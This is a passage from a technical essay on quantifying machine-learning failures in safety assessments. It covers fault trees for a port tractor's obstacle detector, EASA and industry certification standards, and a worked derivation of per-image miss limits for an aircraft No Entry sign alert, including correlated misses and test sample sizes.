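An analyst who leaves all of this to process assurance enters only breakdowns of the camera and its computer in the tree. This avoids counting anything twice but omits the largest contribution. If these breakdowns have a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand and the radar misses one obstacle in 1,000, the calculated probability that both channels fail is 10⁻⁸, whereas the true figure, assuming independence, is 10⁻⁵. Good reviews may remove the mislabelled class, the conversion fault and even the wrong requirement,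 but they won't remove the six misses for which nobody did anything wrong.

A second treatment counts the errors as part of the measured failure rate. If the team tests on the tractor's chip, it measures 7 misses per 1,000 demands, which includes the conversion fault even if nobody knows it exists. If the team tests only the trained network, it measures 6. Neither test detects the other 3, because the test images carry the same wrong labels as the training images and follow the same wrong requirement. Collecting more images of the same kind only makes the team more certain of the wrong number. The money is better spent having other people write their own labelling instructions, starting from what the tractor can hit in the port, and relabel a sample of the test images.

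This treatment counts no error twice in the tree, but a developer may still be tempted to use the same evidence twice, by citing the low measured rate to request a lower assurance level with fewer checks of labels and requirements. Those checks are the reason for believing the rate, and without them the true rate could be well above the measured 7 in 1,000.

An analyst can make the gap explicit by giving development errors their own basic event. The camera's OR gate then has one input for measured misses and another for development errors. If the second input covers every development error, its probability is 0.004. Adding the 0.007 from the test on the chip gives 0.011 instead of 0.010, because both figures include the conversion fault. To avoid counting it twice, the analyst has to define the event as a development error that the test could not have revealed, which has a probability of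 0.003.

Double counting at least errs on the safe side. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has the table above, so the 0.003 has to come from somewhere. One could write it as

d = π × s,

where π is the probability that the design contains such an error, and s is the share of demands on which the error would cause a miss. Suppose that an analyst judges from past projects that there is a 10 per cent chance of a mislabelled class, and that it would cause misses on 2 per cent of demands. Then d = 0.002. But no tractor has this failure probability. Either the error is absent and contributes nothing, or it is there and every tractor in the fleet misses 20 obstacles in 1,000 because of it. The average is reasonable for a regulator who approves many designs, and of little use to the port that has bought one of them. The value of π is also a judgement about a development team, much like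 the probability that a software channel is perfect, and is harder to defend than a count of misses.

The event can be useful even without a probability. If "the height requirement is wrong" is an input to the OR gates of both the camera and the radar, it is a minimal cut set by itself, so the requirement needs the full assurance level. An analyst can also calculate how large the hidden part of the camera's failure probability could be before the system misses its target. If the camera and radar together may fail on at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, and the radar's probability is still 0.001, the camera may miss 20 obstacles in 1,000. Of these, 7 are already measured, so up to 13 can be hidden.

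The most defensible arrangement combines parts of all three. The fault tree contains the failure rate measured on the final hardware. The severity of the failure sets the assurance level, so a lower measured rate does not reduce it. Errors that tests cannot reveal appear in the tree as named events, with a number only where someone can justify one. This leaves the size of the hidden errors unknown, but it prevents readers from mistaking a good test result for evidence about them.

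### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance for applicants and not yet regulation, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Its general principle is that a learned component must not create more risk than an equivalent conventional system.

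Three objectives concern the safety assessment. SA-01 calls for an assessment of every system that contains a learned component, including anything specific to machine learning. SA-02 calls for the applicant to decide which data to record in service. SA-03 calls for metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions still hold.

Under SA-01, EASA expects both an assurance level and numbers. In a quantitative assessment, performance metrics must provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes. The applicant lists these failure modes, chooses metrics that correspond to them, and adds a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on the development data and the expected error on new inputs. If a network misses 0.4 per cent of the obstacles in its development data and the gap is at most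 0.3 percentage points, 0.7 per cent is a conservative estimate of the model's miss rate. The applicant then works out how post-processing changes this rate. If the margin is too large for the safety target, the applicant can constrain the training to get a tighter bound on the gap, or change the system architecture.

EASA warns that such errors are averages over all inputs. It tells applicants to look for regions of the operating domain where the error is unusually high, and acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis needs further investigation. It also requires applicants to evaluate both the trained model and the version that runs on the target platform, and to feed the results back into the safety assessment. These evaluations should catch the conversion fault, but they would not catch the people labelled as cargo, because the error on the development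 data is measured against the wrong labels and a bound on the gap cannot correct that. For such mistakes EASA relies on learning assurance, its name for development assurance adapted to data and training. Data from service could also reveal them, since a near miss with a person sitting on the ground counts as one however the images were labelled, but these data are available only after the system is in use.

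EASA currently accepts no learned component that contains items at level A or B. It also rules out lowering the levels of items inside a learned component, so a developer cannot put a checking program around a network within the same component and use it to lower the network's level from C to D. Different learned components in one system may have different levels. Combined with the table of functional failure sets, these limits mean that a learned component and one conventional part cannot both be at level B when the top event is catastrophic. Either the conventional part must meet level A, with the learned component at level C, or two conventional parts must meet level B, with the learned component as a third member. In each case, a mistake in the learned component must not by itself be worse than major, and someone must show that the parts are independent.

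Pai finds that the available guidance, including EASA's, links metrics to safety objectives but does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from an allocated numerical target, or which values of a metric are admissible. He analyzes the aircraft braking alert to try to fill this gap.

EASA has begun to move from guidance to regulation. Its overview for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026) says that it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal is to connect this general framework to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that this second proposal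 was planned for 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the first proposal at first limits how critical a learned system may be and does not allow learning during operation. Regulatory staff at the training company CAE add there that applicants would have to assess both traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper in its current plan. In its September 2026 overview, EASA still listed the document as a proposed issue and again asked for a clear link between AI assurance and the aviation safety assessment.

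Industry is writing its own standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (US-based, group G-34) and EUROCAE (European, group WG-114). In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from a first ballot to deal with, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

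The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For equipment on aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, which is also EASA's limit. For air traffic systems on the ground, which have their own assurance levels, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper allows.

The committee's position on numbers is less clear. SAE International & EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They treat only failures of the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as random. This sounds like the conventional approach, but the same presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement.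 A network that is allowed to miss up to 1 per cent of obstacles, and misses 0.6 per cent, is then correct software. The tractor still fails to detect six obstacles in 1,000, so the system's safety assessment has to include that figure even if the model has passed its qualification.

In a July 2026 report for the FAA, researchers at GE study a more ambitious case, a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centre line after touchdown (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*). Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The researchers assume level A, two levels above the limit in Europe, to test their method on a harder case than their earlier level D example. The report does not represent FAA policy.

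The method rests on three overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the users and the aircraft need, so a wrong height requirement would violate it. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions, so a conversion fault would violate it. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. It covers unspecified behaviour such as a network having learned to recognise people by their reflective vests.

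Paul and colleagues argue for each property from explicit premises, and connect the network's accuracy, robustness and training data to system hazards. This is a good way to expose a mistake that the training and test data share, because "the labels are right" becomes a premise that needs its own evidence. The argument still needs an error rate, because a network that is sometimes wrong can satisfy Correctness only if its specification permits a certain rate of errors, and the fault tree has to show whether the aircraft can tolerate that rate.

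### Standards for industry, railways and cars

IEC 61508 makes nearly the same division as aviation. It calls failures that follow from development errors systematic, and requires more rigorous methods against them as the safety integrity level rises. The standard grades protection against such errors by systematic capability. Two independent elements that each qualify for one level of systematic capability may together count for the next level up, much as two functions at level B can stand in for one at level A in aviation. Braband and Schäbe depart from this division by proposing to count a model's errors against the budget for random failures, which amounts to letting a measured rate account for them.

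One line in the software part of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 and above. It offers little guidance on other uses of AI, such as a camera that detects obstacles. For industrial plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2025) proposed adapting fault trees and three other established methods to AI so that traditional engineers and AI specialists can use them together. HSE noted that the proposal does not change existing guidance.

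In railway signalling, EN 50129 likewise applies the calculated hazard rate to random failures and requires evidence of quality and safety management for everything else. A SIL 4 label on a program therefore means that its developers followed the strictest set of methods, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Aviation has one broad category of development errors, while carmakers work with two standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults. O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at the certification company exida, explains that a higher automotive integrity level brings stricter design and validation and a lower permitted probability of hardware failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because either the performance or the specification is insufficient. The conversion fault would therefore come under ISO 26262, while the missing person on the ground and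 the network's ordinary misses would come under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also lets developers set a numerical validation target, such as a number of driving hours without a certain hazardous behaviour. Driving through the real port could reveal that the height requirement is wrong, which a test set built from that requirement would not show.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, applies both standards to learned components. ISO's draft has a separate group of definitions for root causes, errors and failures. According to All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles*, a single metric or a final test report is not enough to prove safety under the specification, which also calls for evidence about requirements, architecture, data, safeguards and operation. A pedestrian detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy can still make hundreds of errors, and the developer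 has to find out what they have in common.

ISO and IEC also published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that can meet existing safety standards as they are, those that can do so only with additional methods, and those for which no adequate set of methods is known. It also grades uses by how directly the AI can affect safety, from automatic decisions within a safety function to uses with no effect on that function. A technical report contains no binding requirements, and the two organisations began work on TS 22440 to provide some. The classification helps an engineer decide whether a learned component belongs in the system, but it does not supply a probability for the component's basic event in a fault tree.

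## A learned component as a basic event: the aircraft braking alert

An analyst can work up or down a fault tree that contains a learned component. They can enter the component's measured error rate at the bottom and calculate the probability of the top event, as in the tractor's tree. Or they can start from the quantitative safety target at the top and calculate the component's maximum allowable error rate. Pai works from the top down, for a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. He believes his paper is the first to connect a safety target systematically to the performance of a trained model.

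The example comes from *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, in which Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a hypothetical classifier for airport signs and considered three uses for it. It could read signs aloud to a pilot, alert the crew to a No Entry sign and brake if they did not react, or guide an aircraft with no pilot. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), used the braking system as a case study in safety assessment. Pai then corrected the case study's fault tree and replaced part of its calculation.

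### Twelve images in just over a second

Pre-processing converts video from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft into images like those used to train a convolutional network. The network checks each image separately for a No Entry sign. Post-processing collects twelve successive results and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in any order. The confirmation goes to the emergency braking controller, which sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

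Pai defines the learned component as the network on its hardware plus the pre- and post-processing. He says Dmitriev and colleagues had no pre-processing and put the confirmation step in the braking controller, so their learned component was in effect the network alone. This boundary determines what the safety target applies to. With Pai's boundary, the target limits how often the component fails to confirm a sign, and the component can meet it even if the network misses individual images far more often.

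Pai takes the number twelve from the 2024 paper without repeating the derivation, but his inputs give the same result. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second, and the network has to detect signs up to 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The minimum camera rate in the original sign classifier is 10 images per second, which allows twelve images in that time.

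### Loss, missing alerts and false alerts

The alert can fail in three ways. It can be lost because the system is not working and the crew do not know it. It can be missing while the system is running because the learned component did not confirm a sign that was there. Or it can be false, meaning the system gives the alert when there is no sign.

Dmitriev and colleagues listed two failure conditions, loss and malfunction of the alert. They rated both as minor because pilots look out for signs anyway and the alert is an extra layer of protection for a distracted crew. The limit for each is therefore 10⁻³ per flight hour.

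According to Pai, the 2024 paper recognised only false alerts as a malfunction and wrongly treated a missing alert as a loss. The crew hears nothing in either case, but a loss means that something is unavailable, and an alert can be missing while every part of the system works as built. Pai therefore moves missing alerts to the malfunction tree, where they share a budget with false alerts instead of with breakdowns that silence the system.

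His revised tree has this structure:

- Top event: the proximity alert malfunctions. Any of the following is enough to cause it.
  - The flight warning system gives a wrong indication.
  - Some other hardware fails at random.
  - The braking controller malfunctions because the learned component does. The learned component either fails to confirm a sign that is there or confirms one that is not.

The fault tree leaves out errors in the conventional software of the controller and the warning system, as is usual in aviation. All the gates are OR gates, so every basic event is a minimal cut set by itself. Pai calls this a single-channel architecture and kept it as the least favourable case, because a redundant design could allow its learned component a higher failure probability. The FAA would reject such a tree for a catastrophic top event, however low the calculated probabilities.

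The top event covers only a failure of the alert. For the aircraft to enter a prohibited area, the pilots must also overlook the sign, and the tree has no event for that. One cannot simply multiply the two probabilities, because fog that hides a sign from the camera may also hide it from the pilots.

### From 10⁻³ per flight hour to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign

Pai keeps the budget from the 2024 paper, which allows the top event to occur 10⁻³ times per flight hour and the learned component to malfunction with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. He halves the malfunction probability to 2 × 10⁻⁴ to account for two signs per flight, and gives the average flight length as four hours.

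These figures are in different units, and the learned component's share of the limit depends on how one converts them. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a software manual, explains that aviation fault trees usually give the top event's probability per flight or per flight hour, and that exposure times depend on the length of the flight and its phases. Over a four-hour flight, a limit of 10⁻³ per hour amounts to 4 × 10⁻³, and the learned component is allocated a tenth of that. But taxiing is a single phase of flight, and the FAA's rule for failures tied to one phase limits the top event to 10⁻³ per flight. The learned component then accounts for 40 per cent of the limit, leaving 6 × 10⁻⁴ for everything else. The allocation fits within the limit either way, but with a much smaller margin in the second case.

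The halved figure is harder to interpret because Pai calls it a probability per flight in one place, per taxi operation in another, and "per flight (taxi operation)" in a third. The halving makes sense if 2 × 10⁻⁴ is the limit for each sign. That limit would also apply to each taxi operation if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one after landing. This step does not use the four hours.

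If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were the limit for a whole flight with two signs, each sign would be allowed only 10⁻⁴, and the network's maximum miss probability per image would fall slightly, from 0.124 to 0.111. Pai finally chooses 0.1, which satisfies both readings. With a smaller margin, the ambiguity could have led to a requirement that was too weak.

### From one sign to one image

Pai now considers only cases in which a sign is present. He counts the response to an image as a hit if the network finds the sign, labels it correctly and puts the box around it in the right place, and as a miss otherwise. This definition is conservative, since a slightly misplaced box would probably still be good enough for an alert.

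Suppose that confirmation requires at least 6 hits among the 12 images. The component then fails when it has 7 misses or more, which corresponds to a 7-of-12 gate. If the network misses each image with the same probability p, independently of the others, and M is the number of misses, the binomial formula for such a gate gives

P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

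With p = 0.1, the terms are:

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.32 × 10⁻⁵
- 9 or more misses: about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵

Together they come to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches the target of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124, which is therefore the highest miss probability allowed. A network that misses about one sign image in eight would meet the target, provided that its misses are independent.

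The number of hits needed for confirmation is a design choice. Solving the same formula for neighbouring thresholds gives:

| Hits needed to confirm | Misses that cause failure | Highest miss probability per image for 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Failure probability per sign if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Pai solves the formula with a graph and gets a slightly different range for these three thresholds, about 0.087 to 0.177. He chooses 6 hits and derives ten requirements from the result. The top requirement sets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for failing to confirm a sign. The requirements below it include the confirmation rule, a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image, and the same limit expressed as a recall of at least 0.9 on test data. Recall is the share of sign images in which the network finds the sign. The true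 error rate on new images, which nobody can measure exactly, may be as high as 0.124, and the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 is a margin for the test's uncertainty.

The 2024 paper set a more lenient requirement. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 hits, though they acknowledged that the binomial distribution would be more precise. Pai finds little justification for these choices. With a miss probability of 0.19 and failure at 8 misses, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target for each sign. That result equals the budget before halving, which may be a coincidence.

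A Poisson distribution describes a count with no upper limit, and it approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each event is rare. Neither condition holds for twelve images and a miss probability of 0.19, but the approximation does not explain why the requirement was lenient. A Poisson distribution with the same average number of misses, 12 × 0.19 = 2.28, gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻³ for 8 or more misses. This is six times the binomial figure and would have led to a stricter requirement.

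### Twelve looks at the same sign

Whichever distribution one uses, the calculation assumes that a miss in one image does not affect the probability of a miss in the next. That is implausible for twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues) lists the conditions that its images of airport signs must cover, including weather, time of day and distance from the sign. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the distance changes from image to image, but the weather, the time of day and the state of the sign do not. The sign may be dirty, faded or half hidden by a parked vehicle in every image.

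*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) also uses a fault tree and makes the same assumption as Pai, that detection results on different samples over time are independent.

To see how much depends on it, give each sign its own miss probability q, and treat the twelve images as independent only for a given sign. The failure probability is then the average, over all signs, of the binomial formula with q in place of p. Suppose that 1 per cent of signs are hard, with q = 0.9, and that the other 99 per cent have q = 0.092. The average is still

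0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.092 = 0.1,

so the network meets the requirement for a single image exactly. But it fails on almost every hard sign, because the chance of getting 6 hits out of 12 at 0.1 each is only about 5 in 10,000. The ordinary signs add just 3 × 10⁻⁵. The component therefore fails on about 1 per cent of all signs, which is fifty times the target.

The miss probability q can also vary smoothly from sign to sign. The next table includes two cases where q follows a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The miss probability per image averages 0.1 in every row.

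| How the misses are spread | Failure probability per sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| Correlation of 0.01 between two images of one sign | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | just below |
| Correlation of 0.1 between two images of one sign | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 1 per cent of signs missed with probability 0.9 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| Worst possible arrangement | 0.17 | 860 times |

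A correlation of just 0.01 uses up nearly all of the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. The example in which 1 per cent of signs are hard has a correlation of only 0.07, so an engineer looking for strong dependence between images could easily overlook it.

The bound in the last row holds for any dependence between misses. Twelve images contain 1.2 misses on average, and a failure requires at least 7, so at most 1.2/7 of all signs, or 17 per cent, can end in failure. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ without assuming independence would require a miss probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/12, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image. Assuming independence therefore raises the miss probability allowed per image by a factor of about a thousand.

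Doubling the speed of the camera and network would produce 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds. With a threshold of 12 hits, the component would still miss about 1 per cent of all signs, because the hard signs would still be hard. If misses were independent, with a probability of 0.1 per image, the failure probability would fall below 10⁻⁷. Voting over successive images corrects for misses caused by brief disturbances, such as a reflection that lasts a tenth of a second, but not for misses whose cause lasts as long as the approach.

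### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that his model breaks the independence condition, but says he uses it only to set requirements. He says engineers may not use the model to verify that the component meets them, and must test the component against all ten requirements on realistic, correlated data. He adds that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", because he derived them from that target.

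The rule about verification protects the final product. The first of the ten requirements is the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. If engineers test this limit directly, on whole approaches to real signs, a network for which 1 per cent of signs are hard fails the test even though it passes on single images. This test requires no assumption about dependence between images, so a wrong assumption cannot mislead the engineers.

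The claim that the requirements meet the target by construction is weaker. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so any component verified against the requirements will also meet the target. This is trivially true if the verification covers the per-sign limit, but false for the per-image limit, because a network can meet the 0.1 limit and still exceed the safety target fiftyfold. A component can also be safe without meeting the per-image limit. A network that missed every third image of every sign would have a miss probability of 0.33 but would never fail, because it would miss only 4 images in 12.

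The permissible error rate on single images, which Pai set out to derive, is therefore only a design aim. Meeting it neither guarantees that the system will meet its target nor is necessary for that. The rate can still be useful early on, for example to rule out a network that misses 30 per cent of images at random, which would give a failure probability of nearly 4 per cent per sign. But a team can spend months training a network to a recall of 0.9 and only then learn from the test on whole approaches that the component is unacceptable.

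That test also requires much more data, because only separate encounters provide separate evidence about the limit per sign, and twelve thousand images may show a thousand signs or just one. Pai's minimum of some 26,000 independent test samples applies to the error on single images. For the sign classifier's first dataset, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel selected 500 images from a flight simulator, where a script had captured each sign from various positions, and added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. They shuffled the simulated images before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. A test set made this way can contain signs that also appear in the training set, and an average over its images does not show whether the misses are concentrated on a few signs. This was acceptable for their purpose, a demonstration at the lowest assurance level that has safety requirements.

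One of Pai's requirements looks as if it might close the gap. He limits the share of misses in a set of twelve images to 0.187, which he obtains by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by twelve:

(1.2 + 1.04)/12 = 0.187.

This limit allows 2 misses out of 12. If it were applied to every set, it would expose the hard signs, but it would also reject a network that fits the binomial model exactly, because such a network has 3 or more misses on 11 per cent of signs. If it were applied to an average over many sets, it would be weaker than the limit of 0.1 that Pai has already imposed.

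A requirement on the spread of misses between signs would be a more useful addition. If the network misses ordinary signs with a probability of 0.1 per image, the target allows about one sign in 6,700 (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) to be missed persistently. With this requirement written down at the start, the developers would know to look for difficult signs and collect training images of them, instead of improving average performance. The requirement would still be very hard to verify, but the team would at least know that when planning its data collection.

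### What the tree leaves out

Pai's basic event covers both failure modes of the learned component, but his calculation allocates the whole target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs. He concedes that leaving out false positives and misclassifications makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. Allocating half of the target to false alerts would lower the highest permissible miss probability from 0.124 to 0.111.

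False alerts also have far more opportunities to occur. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight, but none is in view for most of the time it spends taxiing. Suppose that it taxis for ten minutes with no sign in view, which gives 500 separate sets of twelve images, and that the network mistakenly reports a sign in 5 per cent of the images. If errors are independent and the threshold is 6, the probability of a false confirmation is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for each set and 5.6 × 10⁻³ for the whole taxi operation, which is 28 times the target.

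Changing the threshold also affects the two modes in opposite ways. Lowering it from 6 hits to 5 makes missed signs about 15 times rarer when p is 0.1, but makes false confirmations about 17 times more frequent in this example. An analyst who considers only missed signs will always prefer the lower threshold. Pai proposes extending the method with a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes for each image.

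Pai also assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and does not move on its mount, that the scene contains nothing that resembles a No Entry sign, that no data are lost or altered on the way, and that pre-processing adds nothing harmful to the images. The event for random hardware failures could cover a camera that stops working. A dirty lens is harder to place, because the camera still delivers images and the network still responds to them. Dirt would raise the miss probability for all twelve images at once, and for every other sign on the route until someone cleaned the lens.

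The aircraft's fault tree also has no separate event for a correct answer that comes too late. The paper on out-of-distribution detectors, which are monitors for inputs unlike the training data, includes one in its fault tree. In that tree, the main detector can give a false negative or miss its deadline, and in either case the system fails if the monitor does not override it. In the aircraft, a network that slowed to half its intended speed would deliver six results in 1.2 seconds instead of twelve. A threshold of 6 hits would then require all six to be correct, and at a miss probability of 0.1 the network would fail on 47 per cent of signs.

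Robustness, the ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal inputs, is missing from the calculation as well. Pai suggests dividing the total error rate R into two parts,

R = R_r + R_g,

where R_r comes from abnormal inputs and R_g from ordinary inputs that the network has not seen before. The limit of 0.124 would apply to the sum, so if abnormal inputs accounted for 0.02, only 0.104 would remain for the rest. He leaves the measurement of R_r to future work. Such a budget would again be an average over images, and abnormal conditions such as heavy rain are likely to affect a whole approach. An R_r of 0.009 is enough to produce the failure rate of 1 per cent, if it comes from 1 per cent of signs that the network misses nine times out of ten.

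### When the output is a number

Pai's network classifies each image as yes or no, so it is easy to define an error. Many other networks estimate a quantity, and nearly every estimate is off by some amount. Dalla Corte's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), examines a network of this kind in a system that aligns a helicopter with a runway. Dalla Corte developed the case with the manufacturer Leonardo. This system is different from the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied for the FAA.

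Dalla Corte introduces the exceedance rate, the share of outputs beyond an acceptable threshold. This turns a continuous error into a count of right and wrong answers, from which one could calculate a failure probability as for the sign detector. The threshold then has to depend on the aircraft, for example on how far it can safely stray.

Dalla Corte proposes three quantitative requirements: a global metric, a local metric and an operational tolerance. The local metric is the most interesting addition for the braking alert, whose analysis depends on a single average. Separate limits for signs in fog and in clear weather would expose at least the hard signs that share a known condition. But he leaves the conversion of the exceedance rate to a failure probability per flight hour for future work, and without it an analyst cannot compare the rate with the target at the top of a fault tree.

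## Where the numbers come from and how uncertain they are

The limits in the braking example are requirements, and someone still has to check whether a real component meets them. The analyst should enter in the fault tree either an upper bound on the failure probability or a probability distribution over its values, together with the conditions under which the estimate holds. For the sign detector, the entry could be a miss probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound would hold for one version of the network running on the aircraft's own processor, at European airports, by day and without snow.

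A benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a standard data set, usually comes without a margin of error, counts images instead of encounters, and reflects the mix of examples in the data set. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect training data in balanced proportions so that a network performs well on every class. Suppose a network misses 1 per cent of vehicles and 20 per cent of people on the ground. It misses 10.5 per cent of obstacles on a test set with equal numbers of both, but only 1.2 per cent in a port where people on the ground make up 1 per cent of obstacles. If the difficult class were the common one, the benchmark would understate the miss rate, which is the more dangerous error.

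### Tests without a failure

The most direct method is to expose the component to n independent demands, drawn from the operational profile, and to accept it if it never fails. A component with failure probability p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, n has to be so large that a component exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

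For Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, the test needs about 15,000 signs. At two signs per flight, twenty aircraft that each make three flights a day would pass that many in about four months. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, the test needs 3 × 10⁹ demands. If the limit applies per hour, the test needs 3 × 10⁹ flight hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years.

The 95 per cent is the probability that the test rejects a component exactly at the limit, not the probability that a component that passed is good enough. Braband and Schäbe are stricter because they count the chance of a wrong bound as part of the failure budget. A 5 per cent chance is 250 times the sign detector's entire budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the budget is split equally, with 10⁻⁴ for failures and 10⁻⁴ for a wrong bound, the detector must get through about 92,000 signs without a miss.

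A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. The next table shows how many demands the test needs if the team decides beforehand to tolerate some failures, and how often a component passes if its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, half the limit.

| Failures allowed | Demands needed for 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence | Chance that a component at 10⁻⁴ passes |
|---|---|---|
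| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

To pass the shortest test nine times out of ten, a component has to be about 28 times better than the limit.

A team whose network fails the test can't keep training new ones until one passes. If twenty networks exactly at the limit are each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same test data adds another problem, because developers learn from it what to fix. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the performance guarantee unless the team controls this carefully.

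### Hoeffding's bound

Pai uses a different formula to decide how many images are enough. He takes half of the gap between his two limits per image, 0.1 in the test and 0.124 in use, as the tolerance ε = 0.012, and asks how many samples keep the measured rate within ε of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for independent samples of any quantity between 0 and 1:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

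If this probability may be at most δ, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai chooses δ = 10⁻³, so n ≥ 7.6009/0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images.

The inequality is pessimistic because it has to cover every possible distribution, including a network that is wrong half the time, whose results vary the most. Pai notes that a normal approximation to the binomial distribution could give more favourable sample sizes. With a miss rate of 0.1 and the same δ it gives

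n ≈ 3.29² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.012² ≈ 6,800,

about a quarter of Hoeffding's number. The approximation works well here because such a test contains hundreds of misses. It fails when misses are so rare that the test contains only a handful.

Hoeffding's inequality is valid for rare failures but requires far more samples than necessary. The required sample size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error. With the exact binomial bound, a test without failures requires a sample size that grows only with 1/p, where p is the upper limit to be shown for the failure probability. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability per sign is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, a test without failures needs 15,000 signs with the exact bound and 37 million with the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.

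### Why video frames do not count separately

At 10 images a second, 44 minutes of video contain 26,393 images, but these are not independent samples. A network that misses a sign in one image will probably miss it in the next, so the second miss adds little information.

A safe way to use Hoeffding's inequality is to count signs. The average miss rate over the twelve images of one sign is a single number between 0 and 1, so the team needs 26,393 separate signs, or about 317,000 images. With the normal approximation it can instead multiply the number of images by

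1 + (m − 1)ρ,

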